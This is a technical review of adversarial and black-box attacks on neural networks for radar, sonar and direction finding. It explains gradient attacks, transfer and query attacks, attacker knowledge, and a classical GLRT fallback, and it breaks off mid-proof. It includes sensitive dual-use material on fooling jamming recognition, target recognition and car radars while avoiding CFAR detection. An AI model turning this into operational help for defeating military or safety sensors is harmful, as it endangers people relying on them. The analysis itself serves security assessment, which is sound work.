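# Black-box and transfer attacks on learned radar, sonar and antenna-array models

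## Learned radar, sonar and array models, and how small signals mislead them

Radar and active sonar find objects by transmitting radio waves and sound, respectively, and detecting the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the change in its frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the sensor. Passive sonar only listens. An array, a row or grid of antennas or underwater microphones, also gives direction, because a wave arriving at an angle reaches some sensors before others. Engineers traditionally wrote down a statistical model of echoes and noise and derived the processing from it. Real clutter, the unwanted echoes from ground, sea and rain, often fits such models badly. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks have outperformed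 the older detectors in these conditions. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples.

As with image classifiers, adding a small, carefully computed signal to the input of these networks can change their output, while random noise of the same power would have much less effect. The best-known ways of computing that signal use the network's weights, which an outsider would seldom have for a radar. Anyone judging such a system therefore needs to know what an outsider can do without the weights, which depends partly on the path a signal takes before it reaches the network.

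### From the antenna to the decision

If a truck is 3 km from a radar and approaching at 15 metres per second, the echo of a pulse comes back 20 microseconds after the pulse left. The receiver removes the carrier wave and records the rest as I/Q samples. Each sample is a complex number with an in-phase part (I) and a quadrature part (Q). Its magnitude is the signal's amplitude at that moment, and its angle is the phase.

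At this stage noise may bury the echo. A matched filter recovers it by sliding a copy of the transmitted pulse along the recording and, at each position, multiplying the two and adding up the products. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, write the operation as

y[n] = Σₖ x[k] h[n − k], with h[n] = conj(s[−n]),

where x is the recording, s is the transmitted pulse and conj flips the sign of the phase. Where the copy lines up with an echo, the phases cancel and the products add up to a narrow peak. Elsewhere they mostly cancel each other. The position of the peak gives the truck's distance.

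One pulse gives distance but hardly any information about speed, so the radar sends a train of pulses and stacks the filtered recordings into a matrix, with one row per pulse and one column per distance. The truck moves a little between pulses, which changes the phase of its echo. With a 10 GHz carrier, the echo's frequency shifts by 1 kHz, so if the pulses are 0.1 milliseconds apart, the phase turns by 36 degrees from each pulse to the next. A Fourier transform down the column converts this steady turning into a peak at the truck's speed. The result is a range-Doppler map, with distance on one axis and speed on the other. Automotive radars commonly sweep their frequency instead of sending short pulses. *Radar-STDA* (2023) describes the processing for these radars, in which one Fourier transform along each sweep gives distance and a second across the sweeps gives speed.

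A radar on an aircraft or satellite can also combine the echoes from its whole flight path. Each point on the ground produces its own sequence of phases as the radar passes. A computer undoes this sequence and adds up the echoes, which in effect gives the radar an antenna as long as the path. The result is a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image, which can show individual vehicles.

The next step in the conventional chain is a threshold test, usually the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) test, which compares each cell of the map with the average of its neighbours and reports a detection where the cell exceeds that average by enough. Designers have put neural networks at almost every point of this chain. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) uses a network to replace both the matched filter and the CFAR test. The network in *RadarCNN* (2026) takes in raw I/Q samples, 100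 from each of 400 antenna channels per frame, and sorts indoor objects into five classes. Other networks take the finished map or image as input.

A perturbation that arrives through the antenna passes through every processing step before the network. One of these steps, the matched filter, concentrates an echo into a peak but leaves anything unlike the pulse spread out, so a perturbation that is small relative to the echo in the I/Q samples can be even smaller relative to it on the map. An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding the perturbation directly to the network's input in a computer file, but a transmitter may not be able to produce that perturbation.

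### The tasks, and what a wrong answer costs

Signal detection means deciding whether one recording, or one cell of the map, contains a signal. Zang and colleagues state it as a choice between two hypotheses, that the echo contains only clutter and noise or that it also contains a target's signal. A miss hides an aircraft or a pedestrian, and a false alarm can make a car brake unnecessarily. The errors may also go unnoticed for some time because, as Zang and colleagues point out, the correct answers needed to check a radar are rarely available once it is in service.

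Direction-of-arrival (DoA) estimation outputs an angle. *T-ADD* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists autonomous driving among the uses of DoA estimation. On the road, an error of 10 degrees at 100 metres puts another car about 17 metres to the side of its true position, several lanes away.

Target recognition assigns an object to a class, often from a SAR image. In military use, a wrong classification can lead to an attack on the wrong vehicle. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe in *SRAW-Attack* that networks for this task rely too much on the background around the target, so an attacker can exploit the background as well as the target.

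A receiver uses waveform recognition to identify the types of other people's radars from their signals. This information supports later decisions, according to *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023). For example, a crew whose receiver labels a missile-guidance radar as a navigation radar has no reason to take evasive action. A radar uses jamming recognition to identify the type of interference it faces and choose a countermeasure. According to Xing and colleagues, errors in jamming recognition lead to misidentified targets and lost tracks.

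Human activity recognition commonly uses a spectrogram of the small frequency shifts that moving arms and legs produce. *ASL Trigger Recognition in Mixed Activity/Signing Sequences for RF Sensor-Based User Interfaces* (2021) applies it to American Sign Language, where a mistake means a missed command. The same mistake would be much more serious in a radar used to detect falls in an old person's home.

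Sonar networks do similar work under water, where light and radio travel poorly. They classify and locate objects on the seabed, such as mines and wrecks. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift from analysing recordings after a mission to running the network on board an autonomous vehicle, which steers by the results. A wrong output there can cause a collision, the loss of the vehicle or a useless survey.

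### The array model and the steering vector

Direction finding rests on a short formula. For one distant source at angle θ, the readings of all sensors at time t are

x(t) = a(θ)s(t) + n(t).

Here s(t) is the source's signal, n(t) is noise, and a(θ) is the steering vector, which lists the phase that each sensor picks up because of its position. Take eight sensors in a row, half a wavelength apart, and measure θ from the direction straight ahead. A wave from angle θ has to travel an extra (λ/2) sin θ from each sensor to the next, where λ is the wavelength, and that distance corresponds to a phase of π sin θ. The steering vector is therefore

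a(θ) = [1, e^(−jπ sin θ), e^(−j2π sin θ), …, e^(−j7π sin θ)].

For a source straight ahead, all eight entries equal 1. If the truck is at 30 degrees, the phase step is exactly 90 degrees and the entries are 1, −j, −1, j, 1, −j, −1, j. At 32 degrees, the step is about 95 degrees. This small difference between neighbouring sensors adds up to about 38 degrees at the last sensor, which is why a longer array can separate closer angles. Half-wavelength spacing is the widest at which two different angles in front of the array never give the same phase step.

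The source's own phase, which changes from one snapshot to the next, carries no information about direction. The covariance matrix removes it. For K snapshots it is

R = (1/K) Σ x(t) x(t)ᴴ,

where the superscript H turns the column of readings into a row and flips the sign of every phase. Each entry of R is the average product of one sensor's reading with the conjugate of another's. The source's phase drops out of the product and the phase difference between the two sensors stays. Zheng and colleagues note that the step also discards some information, and some designers therefore give the network the I/Q samples directly.

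In *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing*, Wang and Sahay (2025) use both kinds of input in simulation, with eight sensors at this spacing and an interfering source next to the wanted one. Their detection network takes 500 snapshots of raw I/Q data, or 8,000 numbers. Their DoA network takes two covariance matrices, from before and after the wanted signal starts, and chooses among 61 angles spaced 2 degrees apart.

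### How a small change moves the output

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input, kept within a fixed bound, that raises the network's loss. The loss L(x, y) is the number that training pushes down: it is small when the network gives the true answer y a high probability for the input x. In training the input stays fixed and the weights change. In an attack the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in this form:

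maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of δ and ε is the largest size allowed.

It is easiest to see why a tiny δ can be enough in a network with a single linear layer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins with this case. Such a network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts push the sum the same way. The sum then moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 8,000 inputs, it moves by 8,000 εm. Random shifts of ±ε partly cancel, and for weights of equal size they typically move the sum by only √8,000 εm, or about 89 εm. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual designs are close enough to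 linear for the same reasoning to apply to them too.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input number, and FGSM moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images of handwritten digits.

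Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))].

PGD takes many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the bound, the projection Π brings the result back inside. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their tests used small photographs and digits.

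Papers use the name PGD for different procedures. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) distinguishes PGD from plain iterated FGSM partly by its random starting point. Wang and Sahay start from the clean signal and divide ε evenly among the steps, so the projection never changes the result and their PGD amounts to iterated FGSM.

The momentum form, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*:

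gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

Momentum iterative FGSM keeps a running sum g of past gradients. At each step, it multiplies g by the factor μ, adds the current gradient scaled to a common size, and moves the input along the sign of the result. This keeps a single unusual gradient from diverting the search. With μ = 0, the method reduces to iterated FGSM. Zheng and colleagues use the same formula for DoA estimation under the name Momentum Iterative Method.

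Results on photographs show why MI-FGSM adds a momentum term. Dong and colleagues crafted perturbations on the network Inception v3 and tested them on both that network and Inception v4. One-step FGSM fooled Inception v3 in 72.3% of cases and Inception v4 in 28.2%. Iterated FGSM fooled Inception v3 in 100% of cases but Inception v4 in only 22.8%, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to Inception v3. MI-FGSM also reached 100% on Inception v3 and raised the rate on Inception v4 to 48.8%. A high success rate on the network used to craft a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its effect on other networks.

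### How small is small

Two bounds on the perturbation δ are common. The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so bounding it limits the total energy, which the attacker can concentrate in a few samples or spread over many. The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, so bounding it limits the peak but lets the attacker change every sample by up to that limit. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, call the L2 norm the natural choice for radio because it accounts for power. Xing and colleagues prefer L-infinity, partly because a transmitter can produce only a limited range of amplitudes. For the same ε, the L-infinity bound is much looser. With 8,000 inputs, it permits an L2 norm of up to about 89ε.

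Sadeghi and Larsson proposed the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which puts both on one scale:

PSR = 10 log₁₀(perturbation power / signal power).

At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, the perturbation has one tenth of the signal's power and about 32% of its amplitude. At −20 dB, it has one hundredth of the power and 10% of the amplitude. An FGSM perturbation under an L-infinity bound therefore has a PSR of −20 dB when ε is a tenth of the root-mean-square of the numbers that represent the signal. Zheng and colleagues report the inverse, called the signal-to-interference ratio, so their 20 dB corresponds to a PSR of −20 dB.

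PSR figures need care when studies define the signal differently. Wang and Sahay divide the perturbation's power by the total power the array receives, including noise and the interferer, so −10 dB in their experiments allows a stronger perturbation than −10 dB relative to the wanted signal alone. PSR also doesn't show whether noise masks the perturbation. To determine this, Sadeghi and Larsson add the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, a perturbation at −10 dB PSR on a signal 10 dB above the noise is as strong as the noise.

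The attack success rate can mislead in a similar way. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which concerns networks that recognise individual transmitters, defines it as the share of all test signals mislabelled under attack. By that definition, a network that mislabels 20% of clean signals has a 20% attack success rate before any perturbation. Other studies exclude signals that the network mislabels without an attack.

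### What the attacker has to work with

All three formulas need a gradient, and attacks differ in how they obtain or replace it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and weights of the victim model, the network under attack, and computes the gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the gradient on a surrogate model, a network the attacker owns, and applies the resulting perturbation unchanged to the victim model. This can work because, according to Dong and colleagues, different networks learn similar decision boundaries. In a query attack, the attacker sends trial inputs to the victim model and uses the outputs to improve the perturbation, which an outsider can seldom do with a radar. Transfer and query attacks are both black-box attacks, although the term is used for quite different amounts of background knowledge.

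Ordinary noise jamming transmits enough random power to drown the echo, and it works against any receiver within reach, with or without a neural network. Sadeghi and Larsson compared Gaussian noise with a universal perturbation, a single δ meant to work on many inputs, on a simulated communications task in which a network tells 11 types of modulation apart. With both at a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation cut the network's accuracy by half, and the noise did far less damage. However, the perturbation has this advantage only against networks that respond to that particular δ.

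Spoofing exploits the radar's physics by recording the transmitted pulse and sending back copies, each with its own delay, amplitude and phase. Because the copies keep the shape of the pulse, the matched filter compresses them into sharp peaks, as it would a genuine echo, and the radar reports objects that do not exist. An adversarial perturbation need not resemble an echo, because it exploits the function that the network has learned.

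Xing and colleagues add a perturbation to a train of false echoes, intended to make the radar's jamming recogniser misclassify the type of jamming. The perturbation must also leave the false echoes' peaks intact after the matched filter, without raising the noise floor so far that the radar's CFAR test reveals the jammer.

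## What an attacker has to know, and what studies mean by black-box

"Black-box" means only that the attacker lacks the victim model's weights and gradients. An attack through the antenna also depends on the network's training data, the processing that precedes the network, and the timing and phase of the perturbation when it arrives. An outsider can look up some of these and measure others, but a few are nearly impossible to know. A success rate is hard to interpret without a list of the information and access the attacker had.

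### The network and its training data

A model's weights are the hardest information to get. An outsider would need a leak, an insider, or a captured or purchased unit and a way past its software protection. White-box FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all require the weights.

These attacks also assume the attacker knows the architecture, but it is easier to guess. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that many networks designed for photographs, such as ResNet and VGG, can be used unchanged on SAR images. An outsider can therefore start with a short list of published designs.

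Training data may be public or secret. Zhang and colleagues used MSTAR, a collection of SAR images of ten types of vehicle that the US defence research agency DARPA published. The data behind a military system in service would normally be secret, so Peng and colleagues assume the attacker simulates radar images of its own vehicles. A white-box attack on a single input does not require training data, but an attacker needs data of some kind to train a surrogate model or to make a universal perturbation in the usual way, by fitting it to many examples.

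The label set is the list of answers the network can give. FGSM and PGD use the true label of the input, which an attacker usually knows if the object is their own. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also has to know that it is in the label set. The task often reveals the labels. For example, a gesture-controlled lamp has to recognise the gestures in its manual. The spacing of the angles in a DoA network is less obvious.

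Preprocessing includes the filtering, Fourier transforms, scaling and cropping applied before data reaches the network. An attacker can learn some of it from documentation and standard practice. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, treat the spectrogram computation and the network as one function, so their attacker needs the settings of both to compute the gradient correctly. Their data were one-word speech commands and the electrical emissions of household devices, not radar echoes.

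They also tested a low-pass filter that the attacker had not planned for. On speech, the success rates of FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 40% to below 20% once the filter removed everything above 500 Hz. A universal perturbation confined to the frequencies of speech stayed at 32% or higher. An attacker who knows the signal's frequency range can therefore partly make up for not knowing the filter.

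Some attacks require access as well as knowledge. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, studied a radar that recognises hand gestures from sequences of 50 range-Doppler maps. The software pads shorter gestures with copies of a fixed map, and one of the attacks changes only these copies. A transmitter could not do that, because the software adds the copies after reception. The attacker would need write access to the data before it reaches the neural network. Ozbulak and colleagues list the link between the sensor and the home's server as one possible point of entry.

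### The signal and its path

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, write the signal at a communications receiver under attack as

r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n.

Here x is the transmitted signal, δ is the perturbation and n is noise. Hₜ and Hₐ describe how the paths from the transmitter and the attacker change the amplitude and phase of each sample. For a radar, the target's echo replaces Hₜx. Kim and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the network and two things outside it, the signal at the receiver and the path Hₐ.

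The victim's waveform is part of the clean input, so an attack computed on that input assumes that waveform. An outsider can learn something about the waveform by listening, because a radar has to send its pulses to the target. The input of a passive sonar depends instead on the sounds other objects make.

Timing is harder. In a digital experiment, the perturbation and the input start on exactly the same sample. Coda and colleagues wanted an attack that could play in a loop, so they shifted the perturbation by a random amount at every training step. At a PSR of −10 dB on the speech data, the perturbation fooled the network used to craft it in about 30 to 37% of cases, whatever the shift. A version trained without random shifts reached 35% at perfect alignment but stayed below 15% at every other shift they tried.

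Phase is even harder to get right. At 10 GHz the wavelength is 3 cm, so if the attacker misjudges its distance from the radar by 1.5 cm, the perturbation arrives with its sign reversed. If the network is roughly linear around the input, the perturbation then lowers the loss instead of raising it. Xing and colleagues try to avoid this dependence on phase by averaging over random phases, delays and noise when computing the perturbation.

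The channel and the geometry determine Hₐ. If a radar transmits and receives through the same antenna, an attacker can measure the path from the radar and use it to estimate the path back, which is roughly the reverse. An attacker can't do this with a receiver that never transmits. Kim and colleagues also consider an attacker who knows only the statistical distribution of the channel. *SAIPAS* (2025), a method for misleading SAR target recognition with reflectors on the ground, treats the radar's viewing angle as unknown but names better transfer to unknown networks as future work. An attacker can thus know the network but not the geometry, or the geometry but not the network.

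FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM normally compute a perturbation for one particular input. An outsider can't know that input exactly, because part of the noise n arises inside the receiver. The attacker also has very little time. If it rides on a truck 3 km from a radar, the pulse arrives after 10 microseconds and its echo leaves at once, so any computation that begins when the pulse arrives will finish too late for the start of the echo. A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker prepares it in advance. Xing and colleagues' attacker already knows most of the input because it transmits the false echoes itself.

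The last item is feedback on whether the attack succeeded. A white-box attacker has little need for it, because they can run a copy of the network and see the result, at least for inputs they know. A transfer attack doesn't use feedback, but a query attack depends on it, and getting it is the main difficulty when the target is a radar.

### Where the official taxonomy places these items

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the current official reference for such distinctions. It classifies attacks by, among other things, the stage of a system's life at which they happen and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. All the attacks discussed here happen after training. Weights, architecture, training data, labels, preprocessing, the waveform, the channel and the current input fit naturally under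 knowledge. Transmitting in step with the radar and submitting queries are capabilities.

Distinguishing knowledge from capability is useful for radar because an attacker may have a complete copy of the victim model but no transmitter that can produce the perturbation, or may have excellent equipment but know nothing about the network.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of 164 black-box attacks to draw a finer division for image classifiers, based on whether the attacker can query the victim model, how much each answer reveals, and how good and how plentiful the attacker's own data are. These four criteria also apply to radar, but they leave out timing, phase and the channel. Unlike a photograph uploaded to a classifier, a radio signal changes on its way to the victim.

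### One label, different attackers

Studies disagree on what "black-box" means. *BlackboxBench* (2023) counts transfer attacks as black-box and notes that another survey reserves the term for query attacks. Zheng and colleagues define black-box attacks as relying solely on the model's predictions, but they include transfer attacks, which can work without those predictions. The table shows what attackers have and lack in studies that call them "black-box".

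| Study and task | What the attacker lacks | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Coda and colleagues: speech commands, household devices | Weights | Architecture and training data |
| Ozbulak and colleagues, scenario 1: gestures | Weights | Architecture; data similar to the training data |
| Ozbulak and colleagues, scenario 2: gestures | Weights and architecture | Training data |
| Ozbulak and colleagues, scenario 3: gestures | Weights, architecture and training data | Similar data and a comparable network |
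| Xing and colleagues: jamming recognition | Weights, gradients and architecture | Data structure and feature scheme of the input; equipment that transmits and receives as well as the radar |
| Kim and colleagues: modulation recognition | Full knowledge of the classifier, the channel and the transmitted signal | Limited information about all three |
| Peng and colleagues: SAR target recognition | The victim model and its measured images | Simulated images of the same targets |

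Success rates from different rows measure different things. In Coda and colleagues' test, the surrogate and the victim model share a design and training data and differ only through the randomness of training, so the result shows how well a perturbation transfers from one training run to another. That matters to a manufacturer who retrains a published network on published data, but an outside attacker would rarely have both the design and the data.

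In a study by Ozbulak and colleagues, the same attack, with a small network as the surrogate, succeeded in 79% of cases in scenario 1 and 30% in scenario 3. Both are black-box success rates, but the first estimates the risk after the design has leaked, while the second is closer to the risk from an outsider. Even in scenario 3, the attacker had recordings of other people making the same gestures, taken from the same collection.

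Xing and colleagues withhold the architecture from the attacker, and their attack has to transfer between quite different kinds of network. But their attacker knows the form of the input, which is a considerable advantage over an outsider who has to guess whether the network takes I/Q samples or a spectrogram. Peng and colleagues argue that a SAR attacker will normally have neither the victim model nor its measured data, and that tests that give the attacker the data can therefore mislead.

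A study may also define a black-box attack without testing it. Zhang and colleagues define the black-box setting as one in which the attacker uses a surrogate model, but the success rates they report come from white-box tests, where each attack used the gradients of the network it targeted. Zheng and colleagues likewise test white-box PGD and momentum attacks.

Comparisons between attack methods have the same problem, because a higher success rate may reflect what the attacker knew rather than a better algorithm. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack more knowledge than the older attacks it was compared with. In one case, Suya and colleagues let the older attack use surrogate models too, and the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

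### How a query attack works

In the usual query attack, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes it, the attacker starts with one input that the network classifies correctly. The attacker then has a fixed number of queries to make the network misclassify that input, using a perturbation of limited size. If the queries run out first, the attack fails.

The easier version is the score-based attack, in which the network returns its confidence in every class. Suppose it gives an attacker's drone a score of 0.70 for "drone", 0.25 for "bird" and 0.05 for "other". The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones, which here is 0.45. The network misclassifies the drone once the margin falls below zero.

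*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two ways of lowering such a score. One is to estimate the gradient. The attacker adds a small random change to the input, queries the network, notes how far the margin moved and repeats this for m different changes u₁ to uₘ. A common estimate is

g ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ uᵢ · [M(x + σuᵢ) − M(x)] / σ,

where M is the margin and σ sets the size of the trial changes. Changes that lower the margin count against their own direction, so a step along −g tends to lower it further. The attacker then continues as in PGD, with a fresh estimate at every step. Early attacks tested each input number separately. For an input of 8,000 numbers, that would take 8,001 queries to estimate a single gradient, so later methods use a smaller number of random directions and accept a rougher estimate.

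The other way is random search, in which the attacker proposes a change, makes one query and keeps the change only if the score of the correct class falls. According to Suya and colleagues, random search tends to work better under a fixed L-infinity bound, while gradient estimation is better at finding the smallest perturbation.

In a decision-based attack, the network returns only the label, here "drone" or "bird". Most small changes to the input leave the label unchanged, so the attacker starts with an input that the network already misclassifies, however distorted, and reduces the distortion. *BlackboxBench* describes the aim as finding the misclassified input closest to the original.

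*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) divides the procedure into three steps, which the attacker repeats. First, the attacker makes small random changes to an input near the boundary between "drone" and "bird" and notes the label each one gets. Together these labels indicate the direction of the boundary. Next, the attacker moves the input into the "bird" region. Finally, the attacker uses a binary search to find the boundary again on the line back to the original input, testing the midpoint, keeping the half that contains the change of label, and repeating. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line. After each round the input should lie a little closer to the original.

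Without scores, an attacker needs many more queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger. *BO-DBA* (2021) reported that decision-based attacks of its time needed tens of thousands to millions of queries against a network trained on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, while the best score-based attacks needed fewer than a thousand. *Blacklight* (2020) gave a higher figure for the efficient methods, thousands of queries for a single attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* puts the usual number at hundreds to thousands.

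Few studies, if any, report query counts for attacks on radar, sonar or array networks. Zheng and colleagues describe query attacks on DoA estimation but do not test one. The survey by Aubard and colleagues covers attacks on sonar images, including PGD and a method based on how the seabed scatters sound. Applying the query counts for photographs to these networks is risky. An ImageNet classifier commonly takes in about 150,000 numbers, and attacking a radar network that takes in 8,000 may require fewer queries. But a query sent by radio is far noisier than an uploaded file.

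### What a radar reveals to an outsider

Query attacks developed around online services that answer anyone who sends an input. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, define black-box attacks with reference to such services. They list 50 classic attack methods, 32 of them black-box, and mark none of those 32 as physical attacks. A radar, by contrast, does not report its scores to the objects it observes. Peng and colleagues rule out cloud access to a SAR recognition system because the stakes are too high.

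An outsider can still watch what the radar, or the machine that carries it, does next. Many modern radars point their beam at an object more often once they have begun to track it, and may also change their pulses. A receiver on the object can detect these changes. A radar that has recognised a type of jamming may switch frequency or waveform. An outsider can also see whether a car brakes or whether a gesture-controlled lamp turns on.

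These reactions reveal at most the network's decisions, so the attacker is left with the kind of query attack that needs more queries. They are also an unreliable guide to the network's output. Between the network and a car's brakes there is usually a tracker that waits for several consistent detections, and often a camera whose evidence can overrule the radar. The car may also brake because of a traffic light. A military radar may change its mode on a schedule, or because its operator has noticed something elsewhere. If a SAR satellite records a scene and analysts process it hours later on another continent, the people on the ground may never see any reaction.

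Repeating each query reduces the noise. If the attacker misreads the radar's reaction one time in five, independently each time, repeating every query five times and taking the majority lowers the error rate to about 6% but makes the attack five times as long. Errors with a common cause, such as a camera that overrides the radar each time, do not average out.

The attacker must also transmit, which risks detection. *Blacklight* notes that nearly all the queries in an attack are slightly altered copies of one harmless input, so a defender who records queries can look for such copies. Thousands of odd transmissions from one direction would also make any radar operator suspicious.

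### A budget of 10,000 queries

If a radar produces one frame every 50 milliseconds and the attacker can make one query per frame, an attack with 10,000 queries takes 500 seconds. An attacker on a truck that starts 3 km away and approaches at 15 metres per second would reach the radar after 200 seconds, with 6,000 queries left to make.

The scene changes long before that. The truck moves 75 cm from one frame to the next, and at 10 GHz the phase of its echo makes 50 full turns in that time. Other vehicles move too. A query attack compares outputs for two nearly identical inputs and attributes the difference to the perturbation, but on a road the difference may just as well come from the traffic.

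The total time depends heavily on the kind of attack. Using the figures for photographs, a score-based attack with 1,000 queries would take 50 seconds, but it needs scores that an outsider can't see. A decision-based attack with a million queries would take almost 14 hours. If each query is sent five times, even the 10,000-query attack would take about 42 minutes.

An attack this long is conceivable when the scene barely changes. An indoor radar may monitor an almost unchanged room for hours, and a parked car may face the same wall all night. An attacker could also search for a universal perturbation, which does not depend on a fixed scene, but would then have to test each candidate over many frames.

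An attacker who owns the same product is in the strongest position. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, where its weights stay hidden but the attacker can query it without limit. Similarly, someone who buys a car radar could play one recorded scene to it repeatedly and read the output from its data connection. This removes the problem of a moving scene and most of the feedback problem. The attacker must still transfer the perturbation to another unit, which has its own calibration and perhaps newer software.

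Surrogate models can also reduce the number of queries. Suya and colleagues call such combinations hybrid attacks. Some use the surrogate to find a good starting point for the search, and others use the victim model's answers to choose or improve the surrogate. Against a radar in service, the attacker might prepare ten perturbations on different surrogates, transmit each for a few seconds and keep the one that seems to work. This requires ten rough observations instead of 10,000 exact ones, and success depends mainly on how well perturbations transfer between networks.

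## Direction finding and sonar: theory and white-box tests

Researchers have hardly measured how well perturbations transfer between direction-finding networks or between sonar networks. Most of their experiments give the attacker full access to the network. In some, the experimenters also fed the perturbation to a classical method that the attack did not target. This amounts to a transfer test, so the results help in judging attacks made without that access. An array's geometry also limits what a transmitter can do to it, however much the attacker knows about the network.

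### From antenna readings to the covariance matrix

Many DoA networks take the covariance matrix R as input, but a transmitter can change only the antenna readings. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) attacked such networks in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based DOA Estimation With Covariance Input*. Zheng and colleagues, an overlapping group, cite that paper as a demonstration that adversarial perturbations can cause errors in DoA estimates.

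An attacker can obtain a gradient for the readings themselves by differentiating through the covariance computation. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to R, arranged as a matrix with the same symmetry as R. A small change δ(t) to one snapshot x(t) changes R by about (1/K)[x(t)δ(t)ᴴ + δ(t)x(t)ᴴ]. By the chain rule, the gradient for that snapshot is

∇L = (2/K) G x(t).

For a fixed amount of energy, the most effective small perturbation is therefore proportional to G x(t), where x(t) is the snapshot at time t and G is a matrix that stays constant throughout the recording. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute G, and also needs every snapshot, which an outsider cannot know exactly.

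### A network with a classical test behind it

Wang and Sahay ran the same attacks against a neural network and a classical test. They simulated 30,000 signals for each of two tasks, detection and direction-of-arrival (DoA) estimation, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the signal. For detection, every recording contained an interfering source, and in half of them the wanted signal started at a random moment. For DoA estimation, the recordings were 1,500 snapshots long, and the wanted signal started halfway through, from one of 61 angles between −60 and 60 degrees. A small convolutional network handled each task.

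The classical method is the generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT). It compares how well two explanations fit the data, one with the wanted signal and one without it, after choosing the best values for everything unknown in each. Wang and Sahay use a practical version that compares two neighbouring windows of snapshots. For detection, each window has 10 snapshots and the test computes

T = tr[(R_old + βI)⁻¹ R_new],

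where R_old and R_new are the covariance matrices of the earlier and the later window, tr adds up the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and β is a tiny constant that stabilises the inversion. If nothing new arrives, the two matrices resemble each other and T stays near its usual value. A new source adds power that the earlier window cannot account for, and T rises. The test reports a detection when T passes a threshold that Wang and Sahay chose to give false alarms 5% of the time.

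For DoA estimation, the windows are 750 snapshots long. The test takes the dominant eigenvector of the same matrix product, which represents the strongest new component, and picks the angle whose steering vector best matches it.

The receiver acts on the network's answer at once while the GLRT runs in the background, then switches to the GLRT's answer if the two disagree. The network therefore saves time without affecting the final accuracy, but the receiver may be acting on a wrong answer until the GLRT finishes.

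Wang and Sahay attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD under both L2 and L-infinity bounds. Accuracy fell as the PSR rose, and it fell further for the 61 angles than for the yes-or-no detection task. Training on attacked examples, or cleaning the input with a denoising network, restored some of the accuracy at moderate PSR but failed at higher PSR. The GLRT stayed highly accurate throughout. The letter plots these results but does not tabulate them.

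### What the covariance bound guarantees

To explain the GLRT's accuracy, Wang and Sahay prove a bound on how far a perturbation can move the covariance matrix. Write X for the table of readings, with one row per sensor and one column per snapshot, and Δ for the perturbation in the same format. Leaving aside the subtraction of averages in their proof, the change is

R′ − R = (1/K)(XΔᴴ + ΔXᴴ + ΔΔᴴ).

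The spectral norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, and ‖R‖ = ‖X‖²/K. With r = ‖Δ‖/‖X‖, the relative change therefore satisfies

‖R′ − R‖ / ‖R‖ ≤ 2r + r².

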